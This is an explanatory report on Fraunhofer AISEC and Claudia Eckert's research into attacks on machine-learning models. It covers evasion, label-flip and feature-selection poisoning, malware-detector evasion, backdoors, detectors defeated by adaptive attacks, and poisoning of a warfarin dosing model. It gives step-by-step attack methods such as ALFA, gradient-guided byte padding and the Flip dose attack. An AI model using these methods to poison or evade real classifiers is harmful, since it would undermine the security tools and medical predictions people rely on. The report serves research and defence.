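# Claudia Eckert and Fraunhofer AISEC's research on attacks against machine-learning models

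## The institute, its founding director and the main kinds of attack

Claudia Eckert (born 1959) is a German computer scientist who works on IT security. She received her doctorate from the Technical University of Munich (TUM) in 1993 with a dissertation on building secure distributed systems. From 2001 she held the chair for IT security in Darmstadt and headed the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology (SIT) there. In 2008 she returned to Munich as professor of IT security at TUM.

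The Munich institute began as a project group that Eckert founded in 2009 within SIT, the Darmstadt institute. The group became a research institution of its own on 1 July 2011 and an independent institute in December 2013, according to Fraunhofer AISEC. AISEC stands for Applied and Integrated Security. Its parent body, the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, is a German applied-research organisation funded largely by contract work, so AISEC's roughly 260 staff spend much of their time securing other people's products, including chips, cars, industrial plants and cloud services. Attacks on machine-learning models are one of the institute's many research subjects.

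Eckert remained managing director until the end of September 2026, according to Falling Walls' *Claudia Eckert*. Georg Sigl, a TUM professor and a director of AISEC since 2010, then took over the role. Franziska Boenisch became a director and took up a chair at TUM on 1 October, according to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Press Releases* (2026). She had joined the faculty of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in 2023, and CISPA (2025) describes her field as trustworthy machine learning and data protection, so one of the two people now running AISEC specialises in the subject of this report. acatech's *Executive Board* lists Eckert as a member of AISEC's board of trustees and an Emerita of Excellence at TUM. She also advises on policy and has been a president of acatech, Germany's National Academy of Science and Engineering, since July 2025.

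### Machine learning as a tool and as a target

AISEC's department for this work is called Cognitive Security Technologies. Fraunhofer AISEC's text of the same name, *Cognitive Security Technologies*, divides the field into two parts. The first uses machine learning for security work, such as finding anomalies in network traffic, detecting fraud or exposing faked audio recordings. The second protects the model itself. A face-recognition system that guards a door, for example, needs protection because somebody will try to fool it, as with any other computer system. The rest of this report covers the second part.

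The halves overlap in practice, because a malware detector built with machine learning is a security tool that malware writers have good reason to attack. Much of the early research on attacking models concerned security tools. In a taxonomy of such attacks, the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists work from 2004 on evading the linear classifiers in spam filters, and attacks from 2006 and 2008 that corrupted the training of worm detectors and spam filters. Eckert's chair published its first papers on attacking support vector machines (SVMs) in 2012. SVMs are classifiers that separate two classes by the boundary with the widest margin.

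Eckert's name appears on four papers in the department's publication list, which runs to 2026. All four date from 2015 and 2016. Two are about attacks on the training of models, and the other two are about software bugs and encrypted network traffic. The list does not cover everything that came out of her university chair, but it shows that AISEC's research and Eckert's research are not the same body of work.

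### Threat models

Whether a model is secure depends on who is attacking it. A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *Security of AI-Systems* (2022), a guide from Germany's cybersecurity authority, the Federal Office for Information Security, says engineers should write a threat model before they choose any defence. Three AISEC researchers, though not Eckert, co-wrote its chapter on best practice.

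Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of it. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only query the model by sending inputs and observing the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker might know a neural network's architecture but not the numerical weights it learned in training.

Much research assumes a white-box attacker, who knows everything about the system. According to NIST, this tests the system against the worst possible adversary. Black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows nothing about it, are closer to what most outsiders could really do. The Federal Office for Information Security recommends testing both, since a system's real resilience should lie between the two results. It also notes in its guide that attackers tend to pick up details over time even if they start with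 none.

"White-box" originally referred only to knowledge of the model. The term came to include knowledge of the defence when researchers began to build attacks around the particular defence in use. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat is called an adaptive attack. Adaptive attacks are important for judging any claim of protection because, according to NIST, the field has a history of defences that looked good against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones.

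### The kinds of attack

The main attacks differ in when they happen and in what the attacker has to control.

| Attack | Stage | What the attacker does | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Use of the finished model | Submits an adversarial example: an input changed slightly and on purpose so that the model gets it wrong | Control over the input, plus either knowledge of the model or a way to query it |
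| Poisoning | Training | Corrupts the training data so that the resulting model errs | Control over some training examples, their labels or both |
| Model extraction | Use | Copies the model's behaviour or parameters by querying it and learning from its answers | Query access, often for many queries |
| Inference | Use | Draws conclusions about the training data from the model's outputs | Query access; detailed outputs help |
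| Prompt injection | Use | Writes input text that makes a language model depart from its instructions | A way to get text in front of the model |

In one form of poisoning, label flipping, the attacker changes only the labels of training examples. If a spam filter learns from users' reports, a spammer with enough accounts could flip labels by marking junk as legitimate mail. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker can alter examples but has no control over how they are labeled. Some attackers want to make the model useless in general, while others want it to fail only on a few chosen inputs. A backdoor is an extreme case of the second aim. The attacker gets the model to learn to react to a trigger during training, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, and later presents the trigger to get the output they want. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature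 that need control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use.

Inference attacks expose information about the people or companies whose data trained a model, without changing how the model works. The simplest kind, membership inference, tries to determine whether a given record was in the training set. If a model was trained on the patients of one clinic, confirming that someone's record was included would reveal that they were a patient there. More powerful inference attacks recover whole training examples.

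Attackers can also combine these methods. Someone who can only query a model may build a substitute, use full knowledge of the substitute to craft adversarial examples, and then send those to the original. This often works because different models tend to make the same mistakes, and it works better the more closely the substitute resembles the original in architecture and training data. Besides being a form of theft, model extraction can therefore make a black-box attacker nearly as capable as a white-box one.

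Hardening is any change to a model, its training or its surroundings meant to make attacks harder. For example, limiting the number of queries, or returning only the system's decision and not its full list of probabilities, slows extraction without changing the model. Fraunhofer AISEC describes its service as a test that measures how vulnerable a model is, comparable to the penetration tests that companies commission for their networks, followed by hardening based on the results.

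### A worked evasion attack

Small changes can have large effects even in very simple models. Take a linear classifier with two input features, x₁ and x₂. It multiplies the first by 2 and the second by −1, adds the results and subtracts 0.5:

score = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5

The sign of the score determines the class. The input (1, 1) scores 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so it belongs to the positive class. Suppose an attacker can change each feature by at most 0.2. Since the first weight is positive and the second is negative, lowering x₁ and raising x₂ both lower the score. Moving each feature by 0.2 against the sign of its weight gives (0.8, 1.2), which scores 1.6 − 1.2 − 0.5 = −0.1 and so falls in the negative class.

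The direction of the change matters as much as its size. If the attacker had lowered both features by 0.2, the input (0.8, 0.8) would have scored 0.3 and stayed in its class. The well-chosen step lowers the score by 0.2 × (2 + 1) = 0.6 because the changes to both features reduce it. In that direction, any step larger than 0.5 ÷ 3, or about 0.17 per feature, is enough to change the class.

With two features this is hardly alarming, since 0.2 is a visible change to a value of 1. But the effect of the step grows with the number of features, even though the change to each one stays the same size. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this effect central to their explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. For n features with weights of average size m, a step of size ε moves the score by ε × m × n. Images have thousands of pixels, but even 1,000 features are enough to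 reduce the required step to about 0.0003 per feature, if the score stays at 0.5 and the average weight at 1.5, as in the example.

They tested the idea on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of ordinary test images, but 99% after they shifted each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. People could still read the shifted digits. Neural networks are not linear overall, so for these they used the sign of the gradient instead of the sign of each weight. The gradient's sign shows whether slightly raising or lowering a pixel's value increases the model's error. One such step made a network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits.

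Given an input x, the attacker looks for the smallest change δ that makes the model assign x + δ to a different class. The attack is untargeted if any wrong class will do and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. A short formula gives δ for a linear classifier, but for a neural network the attacker has to search for it, using gradients in a white-box attack and repeated queries or a substitute model in a black-box attack.

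The answer also depends on how "smallest" is defined. If size means the largest change to any single feature, the nearest point on the boundary from (1, 1) is about (0.83, 1.17). If it means straight-line distance, the nearest point is (0.8, 1.1), because changing the feature with the larger weight has more effect. Neither measure matches human perception very well, and outside images the attacker may face quite different limits, such as having to alter malware without stopping it from running.

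### Adversarial training

The standard way to harden a model against evasion is adversarial training. During training, the developer repeatedly attacks the current version of the model and adds the resulting adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. The model learns to give the same answer throughout a small region around each example, but it usually becomes less accurate on unaltered inputs.

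The two-feature example helps explain why making a model resist attacks can reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Suppose the training data contain a genuine member of the negative class at (0.8, 1.2), where the attack ended up. A model that must withstand changes of 0.2 per feature has to classify everything within that distance of (1, 1) as positive and everything within that distance of (0.8, 1.2) as negative. No model can do both, because the two regions overlap. Real data rarely conflict this clearly. A second explanation, which *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes to Ilyas and colleagues, is that some features help a model to classify ordinary inputs but are easy to disturb, so a model trained to resist attacks has to do without them.

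Early results looked better than this. Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, and in one of their set-ups the error rate on ordinary digits fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%. Adding random noise of the same size during training, as a comparison, left the error rate on adversarial digits between 86% and 90%, so the attack's chosen direction made the difference. But handwritten digits are an easy task, and these tests used the same one-step attack as the training. A stronger attack could well have caused more errors.

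Hardening clearly reduces ordinary accuracy on harder images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares hardened models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The models correctly classified 82% to 94% of unaltered images, but only 27% to 64% under attacks that limited the change to each pixel. Even compared with an unhardened model of the same architecture, they were substantially less accurate on unaltered images. Some hardened models did keep up with the ordinary one, but only in tests that limited the straight-line size of the whole change instead.

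The Federal Office for Information Security still calls adversarial training the most feasible defence against evasion and advises considering it for every model exposed to outside inputs. However, it warns that protection against input changes limited by one measure of size may not carry over to another, so developers should train against several measures, each of which requires more computation.

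## 2012 to 2018: poisoning and evading security classifiers

Spam and malware keep changing, so filters must be retrained regularly, and much of their training data comes from the attackers they are meant to stop. Security companies collect new malware with honeypots, machines deliberately left vulnerable so that attackers will infect them. Mail providers retrain their filters on users' reports. An attacker without access to the training database can still send material that ends up in it.

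Battista Biggio of the University of Cagliari and two colleagues then in Germany, Nelson and Laskov, were the first to study what this means for SVMs. In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011), they showed that an attacker who controls some of the training data can subvert an SVM, and they proposed a defence. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), they added one crafted image to a training set of 100 handwritten digits and raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

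### The 2012 label-flip attack

At TUM, Eckert and two of her doctoral students, Han Xiao and Huang Xiao, studied attackers who can change only labels. They asked which labels such an attacker should flip to do the most damage, whereas most earlier research had treated wrong labels as accidents. They presented *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012) at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Montpellier.

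The answer depends on how an SVM learns. Each training example xᵢ has a label yᵢ of +1 or −1, and the SVM gives it a score f(xᵢ) whose sign decides the class. Training looks for the boundary that minimises

γ Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)) + ½‖w‖²

The first term, called the hinge loss, penalizes every example that lies on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The second term, where w is the list of weights, is small when the margin is wide, and γ sets the balance between the two. Such an SVM can leave a few training examples on the wrong side if that widens the margin, so it tolerates some labelling mistakes.

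In a made-up example, a spam filter represents each message as a single number and learns from eight messages. The legitimate ones have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the spam has 7, 8, 9 and 10. With γ = 1, the boundary falls at 5.5, halfway between 4 and 7. An attacker may flip two labels before training.

| Labels flipped | Boundary after training |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5 |
| 2 and 9 | 5.5 |
| 7 and 8 | Between 8 and 9 |
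| 9 and 10 | None: the filter passes every message |

The flips at 2 and 9 shift the boundary in opposite directions and cancel out. Flipping 7 and 8 moves the boundary up, so spam with values between 5.5 and 8 now gets through. Flipping 9 and 10 does even more damage, because the two remaining spam messages then sit between messages labelled legitimate, and no boundary reduces the penalties enough to be worthwhile. All three attacks flip two labels, and the attacker can compare their effects only by working out how the filter will respond to each pair.

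In Xiao, Xiao and Eckert's formulation of the general problem, S is the clean training set, S′ is the set with flipped labels y′, and fₛ and fₛ′ are the classifiers trained on S and S′. V is the loss, and zᵢ is 1 if the attacker flips label i and 0 otherwise.

maximise over z: Σ V(y, fₛ′(x)), summed over a test set T

where fₛ′ minimises γ Σᵢ V(y′ᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + ‖f‖²

and Σᵢ cᵢzᵢ ≤ C

The last line limits the total cost of the attack to C, where cᵢ is the cost of flipping label i. The middle line makes the problem hard, because every combination of flips produces a different classifier, and there are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300. The three tried an exhaustive search but stopped it after a month on a 12-core machine.

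They therefore solved an easier problem:

minimise over z: g(S′, fₛ′) − g(S′, fₛ)

Here g(S′, f) is γ times the total loss of classifier f on the flipped data, plus ‖f‖². The first term is low when the new classifier fits the flipped labels well, and the second is high when the original classifier fits them badly. The attacker is looking for labels that the original SVM would call badly wrong and the retrained one will accept as right. The algorithm, ALFA, goes through these steps:

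1. Train an SVM on the clean data and record each example's loss, once with its true label and once with the opposite label.
2. Replace each yes-or-no decision to flip with a weight between 0 and 1. Within the budget, put the most weight on labels with a high loss under the original SVM and a low loss under the current one.
3. Retrain the SVM on the weighted labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the result stops improving, usually after 5 to 10 rounds.
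5. Flip the labels with the largest weights until the budget runs out.

With 300 training examples, this took about three seconds. The resulting set of flips is good but not guaranteed to be the best.

In the first tests, ALFA flipped 20 of 100 labels in artificial two-dimensional data. The SVMs used a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which compares examples by distance, allowing a curved boundary. Their error rose from 3.2% to 32.4% where a straight line separated the classes, and from 5.1% to 40.8% where a parabola did. Flipping 20 labels at random hardly changed the error.

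The next tests used ten public datasets, with 200 training and 800 test examples each. The test sets had equal numbers of examples from both classes, so an SVM with 50% error is no better than random guessing. The table gives the percentage of training labels that an attacker had to flip to reach 50% error on four of the datasets. "Furthest" is a simple rule that flips the labels of the examples furthest from the boundary first.

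| Dataset | RBF: random | RBF: furthest | RBF: ALFA | Linear: random | Linear: furthest | Linear: ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a9a | 31.5 | 18.8 | 12.0 | 43.7 | 27.1 | 29.8 |
| covtype | 6.6 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 37.0 | 24.6 | 22.6 |
| satimage | 41.8 | 28.7 | 22.3 | 45.4 | 29.8 | 25.5 |
| seismic | 24.0 | 13.5 | 7.4 | 40.7 | 28.3 | 28.7 |

Against RBF SVMs, ALFA needed the fewest flips on all ten datasets. Against linear SVMs, the simple rule did better on four of the ten and tied on a fifth, so the case for ALFA is weaker there than the paper's summary suggests. Xiao and colleagues also beat the defence that Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had proposed in 2011 by adapting ALFA to it, an early example of a successful adaptive attack. The defended SVM coped with random label errors but still performed badly under the attack.

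The percentages depend partly on the datasets. On three of them, including covtype, the RBF SVM already misclassified more than a third of the test examples before any labels were changed, so the attack had to add less error. The training sets were also tiny, and for RBF SVMs the share of labels the attack had to change tended to grow with the amount of data. On a9a, it rose from 7.7% of 100 labels to 14.1% of 300, or from about 8 labels to about 42. Commercial filters are trained on far more examples, and the ten datasets were general benchmarks that included no spam or malware collections.

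The attacker also had to know the whole training set, the learning method and its settings. ALFA chooses which labels to flip from the entire training set, whereas a spammer with a few mail accounts can relabel only the messages that reach those accounts. The formula could account for this limit by giving labels the attacker cannot reach a very high cost cᵢ, but in the experiments every flip had the same cost. The threat is more realistic when strangers are paid to label the data. The paper's example is Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

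### Label flips revisited with the University of Cagliari

By 2014 the TUM group was working with its predecessors. Huang Xiao, Han Xiao and Eckert joined Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Fabio Roli, who headed the pattern-recognition group in Cagliari. Their paper appeared in the journal *Neurocomputing* in 2015. In it, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, put the two groups' earlier attacks into one framework and added two new ones, which made four:

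- ALFA, slightly revised.
- ALFA-tilt, which comes from the 2011 work. It generates many random sets of flips, favouring examples that the SVM classifies with confidence, and keeps the set that rotates the boundary most.
- ALFA-cr, which lets labels take values between −1 and +1, follows the gradient towards higher error and converts the result back into whole flips.
- Correlated clusters, which grows groups of flips through random changes and keeps the groups that do the most damage together.

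The artificial data again had either a straight or a curved dividing line. This time the attacks flipped 20 of the 200 labels. The table gives the test-set error in per cent.

| Attack | Linear SVM, straight line | RBF SVM, straight line | RBF SVM, curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Random flips (best of 10 tries) | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| Furthest first | 4.9 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| ALFA | 4.9 | 10.4 | 14.6 |
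| ALFA-tilt | 5.1 | 16.4 | 8.6 |
| ALFA-cr | 8.0 | 14.5 | 13.1 |
| Correlated clusters | 10.0 | 11.9 | 21.8 |

No attack was the most effective in every case, and the original ALFA did no better than random flips against the linear SVM. The RBF SVM was easier to damage, probably because a few flipped labels can bend a curved boundary. Theorists had earlier recommended kernels like the RBF, whose values are bounded, as protection against corrupted training data. These kernels limit how far an extreme input can pull the boundary, but a label flip doesn't change the inputs.

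The researchers then tested the attacks on five public datasets, with 500 training examples each. They tuned the SVM settings by cross-validation, whereas in 2012 the settings had been fixed in advance. When 20% of the labels were flipped, the four attacks raised the error to close to 50%, while random flips and the two simple distance rules barely reached 30%. The correlated clusters attack was often the most damaging but took much more computing time.

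Xiao and colleagues assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge to measure the worst case, and left attackers with limited knowledge to future work. They said more than the 2012 paper about who could change labels. Some online malware detectors, for example, prompt users to confirm or correct their verdicts and then train on the answers. A detector may also be trained on data from websites that sell fake social-media campaigns, whose operators can pollute the data at the source.

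The paper proposes defences but does not test them. One is to build on SVMs designed for random label errors. Another is to treat training as a game in which a simulated attacker flips labels and the SVM retrains, using information about which labels might be false. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) later built a defence of the second kind in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*. In each round, a simulated attacker flips some of the labels with the most influence on the boundary, and the SVM adjusts. They rejected the simplest version of the game, in which the attacker only tries to raise the hinge loss, because it would mainly guard against flips far from the boundary, which are easy to spot. In their tests, which included ALFA and ALFA-tilt, the defended models stayed more accurate than the alternatives as the number of flips grew. They were motivated partly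 by a new concern, that people also label the data used to train large language models.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) later made one part of the search exact for SVMs whose settings strongly favour a wide margin. In these SVMs, the prediction for a given input is a sum of contributions, one from each training example, and flipping an example's label reverses the sign of its contribution. An attacker does best to flip the largest supporting contributions first, so the method counts these in descending order until they add up to more than half the total. That count is the smallest number of flips that changes the prediction. The method covers one prediction at a time, while ALFA tries to raise the error across a whole test set.

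The damage from poisoning also depends on the model. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping up to 20% of the labels of handwritten digits lowered the accuracy of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, by less than one percentage point. Logistic regression, a linear method, lost about seven points, and a linear SVM lost somewhat less.

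### Poisoning the choice of features

Malware detectors often start from hundreds of measurable properties, or features, and keep only the useful ones. Eckert, Huang Xiao and the Cagliari group, with Gavin Brown of the University of Manchester, asked whether an attacker could corrupt this selection. In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) tested three standard selection methods on PDF files, which criminals like because they can carry scripts and executable code.

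All three methods fit a linear model and penalise large weights. LASSO penalises the sum of their absolute values, which drives many weights to exactly zero, leaving a short list of features. Ridge regression penalises the sum of their squares, which spreads the weight over many features. The elastic net combines both penalties.

The researchers gathered 5,993 malicious and 5,951 harmless PDF files and represented each file by its counts of 114 keywords that describe its internal structure. They trained on 300 files, tested on 5,000 and averaged the results over five random draws. The attacker in this study adds new examples to the training set instead of flipping the labels of existing ones. Starting from an initial set of poison points, the algorithm changes the keyword counts of one point at a time in the direction that raises the model's error, retrains the model and continues until the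 error stops rising. The researchers limited each count to 20 because a single file stuffed with keywords could otherwise have had unlimited influence.

With 75 poison points, which made up 20% of the enlarged training set, LASSO's error rose from 2% to 20%. The other two methods did slightly better. Adding random copies of training files with flipped labels did much less harm.

The list of selected features fell apart much sooner. To measure this, the researchers compared the top k of d features before and after poisoning. If the two lists share r features, the stability index is

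(rd − k²) ÷ (k(d − k))

Identical lists score 1, and lists that agree only by chance score about 0. Two random top-30 lists drawn from 114 keywords would share about eight. Less than 5% poisoned data, or roughly 15 files, brought LASSO's score close to 0. Ridge regression was the most resistant, perhaps because no single feature has much of the total weight. Short feature lists are popular because they need little computation and are easy to interpret, but here they also made the attack easier.

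The study also tested whether the attacks would work if the attacker could not see the training data, a question the *Neurocomputing* paper had left open. In half of the experiments, the attacker used 300 other files from the same sources instead. The attacks worked about as well, so keeping the training set secret gave little protection. However, this attacker still knew the features and the selection method, and the substitute files were about as close to the real data as possible. The attacker also needs the poison to receive the intended label. If antivirus software labels the incoming files, as Xiao and colleagues noted, each poison file has to be built so that the software gives it that label.

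The damage such attacks do depends heavily on the dataset. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, criticized some earlier evaluations for using very small datasets, and ran four leading attacks on linear SVMs with 3% poison. The error rose by less than 4 percentage points on some pairs of handwritten digits but by more than 30 on Enron, a standard collection of spam and ordinary mail. Spam filters were among the systems that had prompted this research. Datasets whose classes lie far apart and vary little are hard to poison, particularly when the attacker has few permissible examples to choose from.

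### Evading a malware detector

The last joint paper of this period, *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues, 2018), moved from attacks on training to evasion, and from linear models and SVMs to deep neural networks. It describes an attack on MalConv, a published network that reads the raw bytes of a Windows program and estimates the probability that it is malware. Bojan Kolosnjaji and Eckert were at TUM, and the other five authors were at Cagliari.

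An attacker can't alter a program as freely as a photograph, because one wrong byte can stop the program from running. The researchers kept the malware working by adding data that the program never uses. They used the network's gradient to choose the added bytes, which makes this a white-box attack.

Kolosnjaji and colleagues trained their own copy of MalConv on half of a collection of 9,195 malicious and 4,000 harmless files, then altered 200 malicious files from the other half. Adding 10,000 bytes to each file, about 1% of what the network reads, made 60% of them pass as harmless. The same amount of random data had little effect. The researchers warned that evasion may have been easier because their training set was smaller than the one used for the original MalConv and their version read only half as many bytes.

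The warning was justified. In *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018) trained the same type of network on 12.5 million files, some of them supplied by the security company FireEye, where two of the three worked. When the three researchers rebuilt the Munich and Cagliari attack, none of the altered files escaped detection. The comparison is imperfect because their network padded short files differently. They also suspected that the attack's repeated updates can undo one another.

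A simpler attack, which makes all its changes in one step, surprisingly worked better against networks trained on more data. With 10,000 added bytes, it succeeded in 1% of cases against a network trained on about 8,600 files, 33% against one trained on 900,000, and 71% against the one trained on 12.5 million. The additional data had also made the detector more accurate. Suciu and colleagues traced the weakness to the network's design, which takes no account of where in a file a pattern occurs.

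They also tested whether files that fooled one network would fool another, and at most 2 in 400 did. Crafting files against a substitute model, which often works with images, almost never worked with these one-step attacks, so an attacker would have needed the detector itself.

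## 2019 to 2026: attacks on neural networks and tests of defences

From 2019 on, most of the institute's papers on attacks deal with deep neural networks. Its Cognitive Security Technologies department produced most of these papers, without Eckert as a co-author. Konstantin Böttinger, who wrote the papers about software bugs and encrypted traffic with her, co-wrote many of them.

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up numbers from the layer before, weighted by learned parameters, and turns the sum into one number, its activation. Deep networks have many layers and often millions of parameters, which rules out some methods that worked on simpler models. The 2015 attack on feature selection had to solve a system of linear equations to find each gradient. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) point out in *Data Poisoning Attacks on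 Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* that the time this takes grows with the cube of the number of parameters. It takes about 1.5 million operations for the 114 parameters in the PDF study, one for each keyword, and 10¹⁸ for a million parameters.

### An alarm for adversarial examples

Adversarial training changes the model. A developer can also leave the model alone and try to spot attacks as they arrive. Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019), in *DLA*, took this route, and all of them worked at AISEC. DLA stands for dense-layer analysis. In a dense layer, every neuron receives the output of every neuron in the layer before. The researchers suspected that adversarial examples produce unusual activations there, whichever attack made them. They built their detector as follows:

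1. Attack the model with a known method and keep the adversarial examples that it gets wrong.
2. Run these and the ordinary training examples through the model, recording the activations in all its dense layers.
3. Train a second network, the alarm model, to tell the two sets of activations apart.
4. In use, run the alarm model alongside the first one. When it raises an alarm, a person looks at the input.

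They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. On handwritten digits, the alarm models scored at least 0.975 against the attack they had trained on. On the small photographs in CIFAR-10, they scored between 0.73 and 0.86. The method also worked on film reviews (0.96) and recorded speech (0.82).

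On average, the alarm models missed 16% of the attacks on photographs and raised a false alarm for 22% of ordinary photographs. These results are weaker than they look because about half of the test images were adversarial, a share few real systems would see. If 10 inputs in 1,000 were attacks, the same error rates would give about 8 correct alarms and 218 false ones.

Sperl and colleagues also thought DLA would most likely catch future attacks, because an alarm model trained on one attack often recognised others. The exception was the Carlini–Wagner attack, one of the strongest at the time. The alarm models' average F1 score against it was about 0.5 on photographs. A detector that flagged every image would score 0.67 on a set with equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial images.

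They then tested an adaptive attack, in which the attacker had full knowledge of both networks and searched for changes that would fool both at once. It succeeded in 99% of cases on digits and 84.1% on photographs, but DLA forced the attacker to make larger, more conspicuous changes to the images. On digits, the average straight-line distance between the original and altered images rose by 62%, compared with about 10% for earlier detectors. On photographs, it rose from 0.14 to 5.06.

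Even this gain depended on the attack. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021), Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues defeated DLA in every attempt with input changes of a commonly used size, and DLA's developers confirmed the result.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a general reason to be suspicious of good detection results by proving that any robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier. Suppose that ordinary inputs raise no alarm, and that every input within distance ε of an ordinary one either gets the right class or raises the alarm. The new classifier takes an input that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2, searches all points within ε/2 of it for one that raises no alarm, and returns that point's class. The search must succeed because the original input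 is within range. Any point it finds is at most ε from the original, so its class is correct.

The search would take far too long in practice, but the argument is useful for checking claims about detectors. Robust classifiers are very hard to build, so a detector whose results seem to imply one has probably not been tested against a strong enough attack. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and the reported results for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any then known.

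Böttinger and Sperl co-wrote the best-practice chapter of a 2022 guide in which the Federal Office for Information Security advises against defences of this kind. The Office lists "certain auxiliary networks" among the defences that attackers can easily get around, and cites Bryniarski and colleagues' paper as evidence. It still recommends attack detection, but as a second line of defence behind adversarial training.

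### Robustness that is only apparent

A model can also pass a test because of gradient masking. Most white-box attacks follow the gradient, so they fail if the gradient carries no useful information, even when adversarial examples are plentiful.

The linear classifier from the worked evasion attack, with the score 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, shows how this happens. Suppose the classifier outputs only 1 for a positive score and 0 for a negative one. The output is then constant around the input (1, 1), so its gradient is zero and an attacker who relies on the gradient can't tell which way to change the input. But the boundary hasn't moved, and (0.8, 1.2) is still on the wrong side of it. A black-box attack, which doesn't need the classifier's own gradient, could still find that point.

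Differential privacy, a standard defence against inference attacks, protects personal data by adding noise during training, so that no single record has much influence on the finished model. In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021), the AISEC researchers Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger ran a broad range of evasion attacks on models trained this way and found that these models tended to be less robust than ordinary ones. With badly chosen training settings, however, gradient masking made the private models look safer than they were.

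Adversarial examples also transferred better between two models trained with differential privacy than between a private model and an ordinary one. An attacker who uses a substitute to attack a private model should therefore do better by training the substitute with differential privacy too, and a developer who tests only with an ordinary substitute may underestimate the model's vulnerability. More generally, defending a model against one kind of attack can weaken it against another, so a single robustness score is a poor measure of its overall security.

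### Poisoning a model that predicts doses

Müller and colleagues studied poisoning of regression models, which predict a number, whereas most earlier studies had looked at classifiers. Their main example was warfarin, a blood thinner that causes bleeding if the dose is too high and clots if it is too low. An international group of 59 contributors had assembled data on 5,528 patients to help predict the right dose. Each contributor supplied 1.7% of the records on average.

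The attacker in the study does not know the model or the training data, but has some similar records and knows which doses would look plausible. The attack, called Flip, is a label flip applied to a number instead of a class. It picks the records whose doses can move furthest within the plausible range, changes each dose to the far end of that range and adds the altered records to the training data. If plausible doses run from 0 to 100 and the attacker holds records with doses of 5, 50 and 90, the best two choices are 5, which becomes 100, and 90, which becomes 0.

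The researchers added 2% poisoned records, roughly what one dishonest contributor could have supplied. The table gives the average difference between predicted and correct doses for five of the seven models they tried. The last column shows the error after applying iTrim, their defence.

| Model | Clean data | 2% poison | 2% poison, then iTrim |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 8.49 | 11.20 | 8.49 |
| Ridge regression | 8.49 | 10.99 | 8.51 |
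| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 9.86 |
| Support vector regression | 10.85 | 12.52 | 11.19 |
| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | 8.41 |

The median error across all seven models rose by 29%. The number of patients whose predicted dose was within 20% of the correct one fell by about a fifth. In a wider test on 26 datasets, 4% poisoned data doubled the mean squared error of most models.

iTrim builds on a defence called Trim, which Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) had proposed in *Manipulating Machine Learning*. Trim fits a model to part of the data, keeps the records that the model predicts best, fits it again to those, and repeats. Poisoned records tend to drop out because they contradict the rest. But the defender has to say in advance how many records to discard. A low guess leaves poison in the data, and a high one throws away genuine patients. The usual way to choose such a setting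 is to try several values on held-out data, but here the held-out data may be poisoned as well.

Müller and colleagues instead ran Trim with a series of guesses and measured the error on the remaining records. This error falls steeply until the poisoned records are gone, then barely falls as more records are discarded. Their method, iTrim, searches for the point where the error levels off, and took about 1.6 minutes per dataset. On the warfarin data, it brought the median error back to 8.51, almost the same as without an attack.

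Huber regression did nearly as well with no special defence, and had the lowest error on clean data. It penalises large errors less steeply than methods that square them, so a few absurd doses can't change the fitted model much. For this dataset, choosing a robust model would have made the attack almost harmless.

The researchers also reported no adaptive attack on iTrim, a test that DLA had faced. Flip produces the most extreme records it can, and these are the easiest for iTrim to find. An attacker who knew about iTrim could choose less extreme doses, which would do less damage per record but be harder to detect. The Federal Office for Information Security criticises many defences against poisoning for lacking such tests and warns of "a false sense of security".

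### Copied models and watermarks

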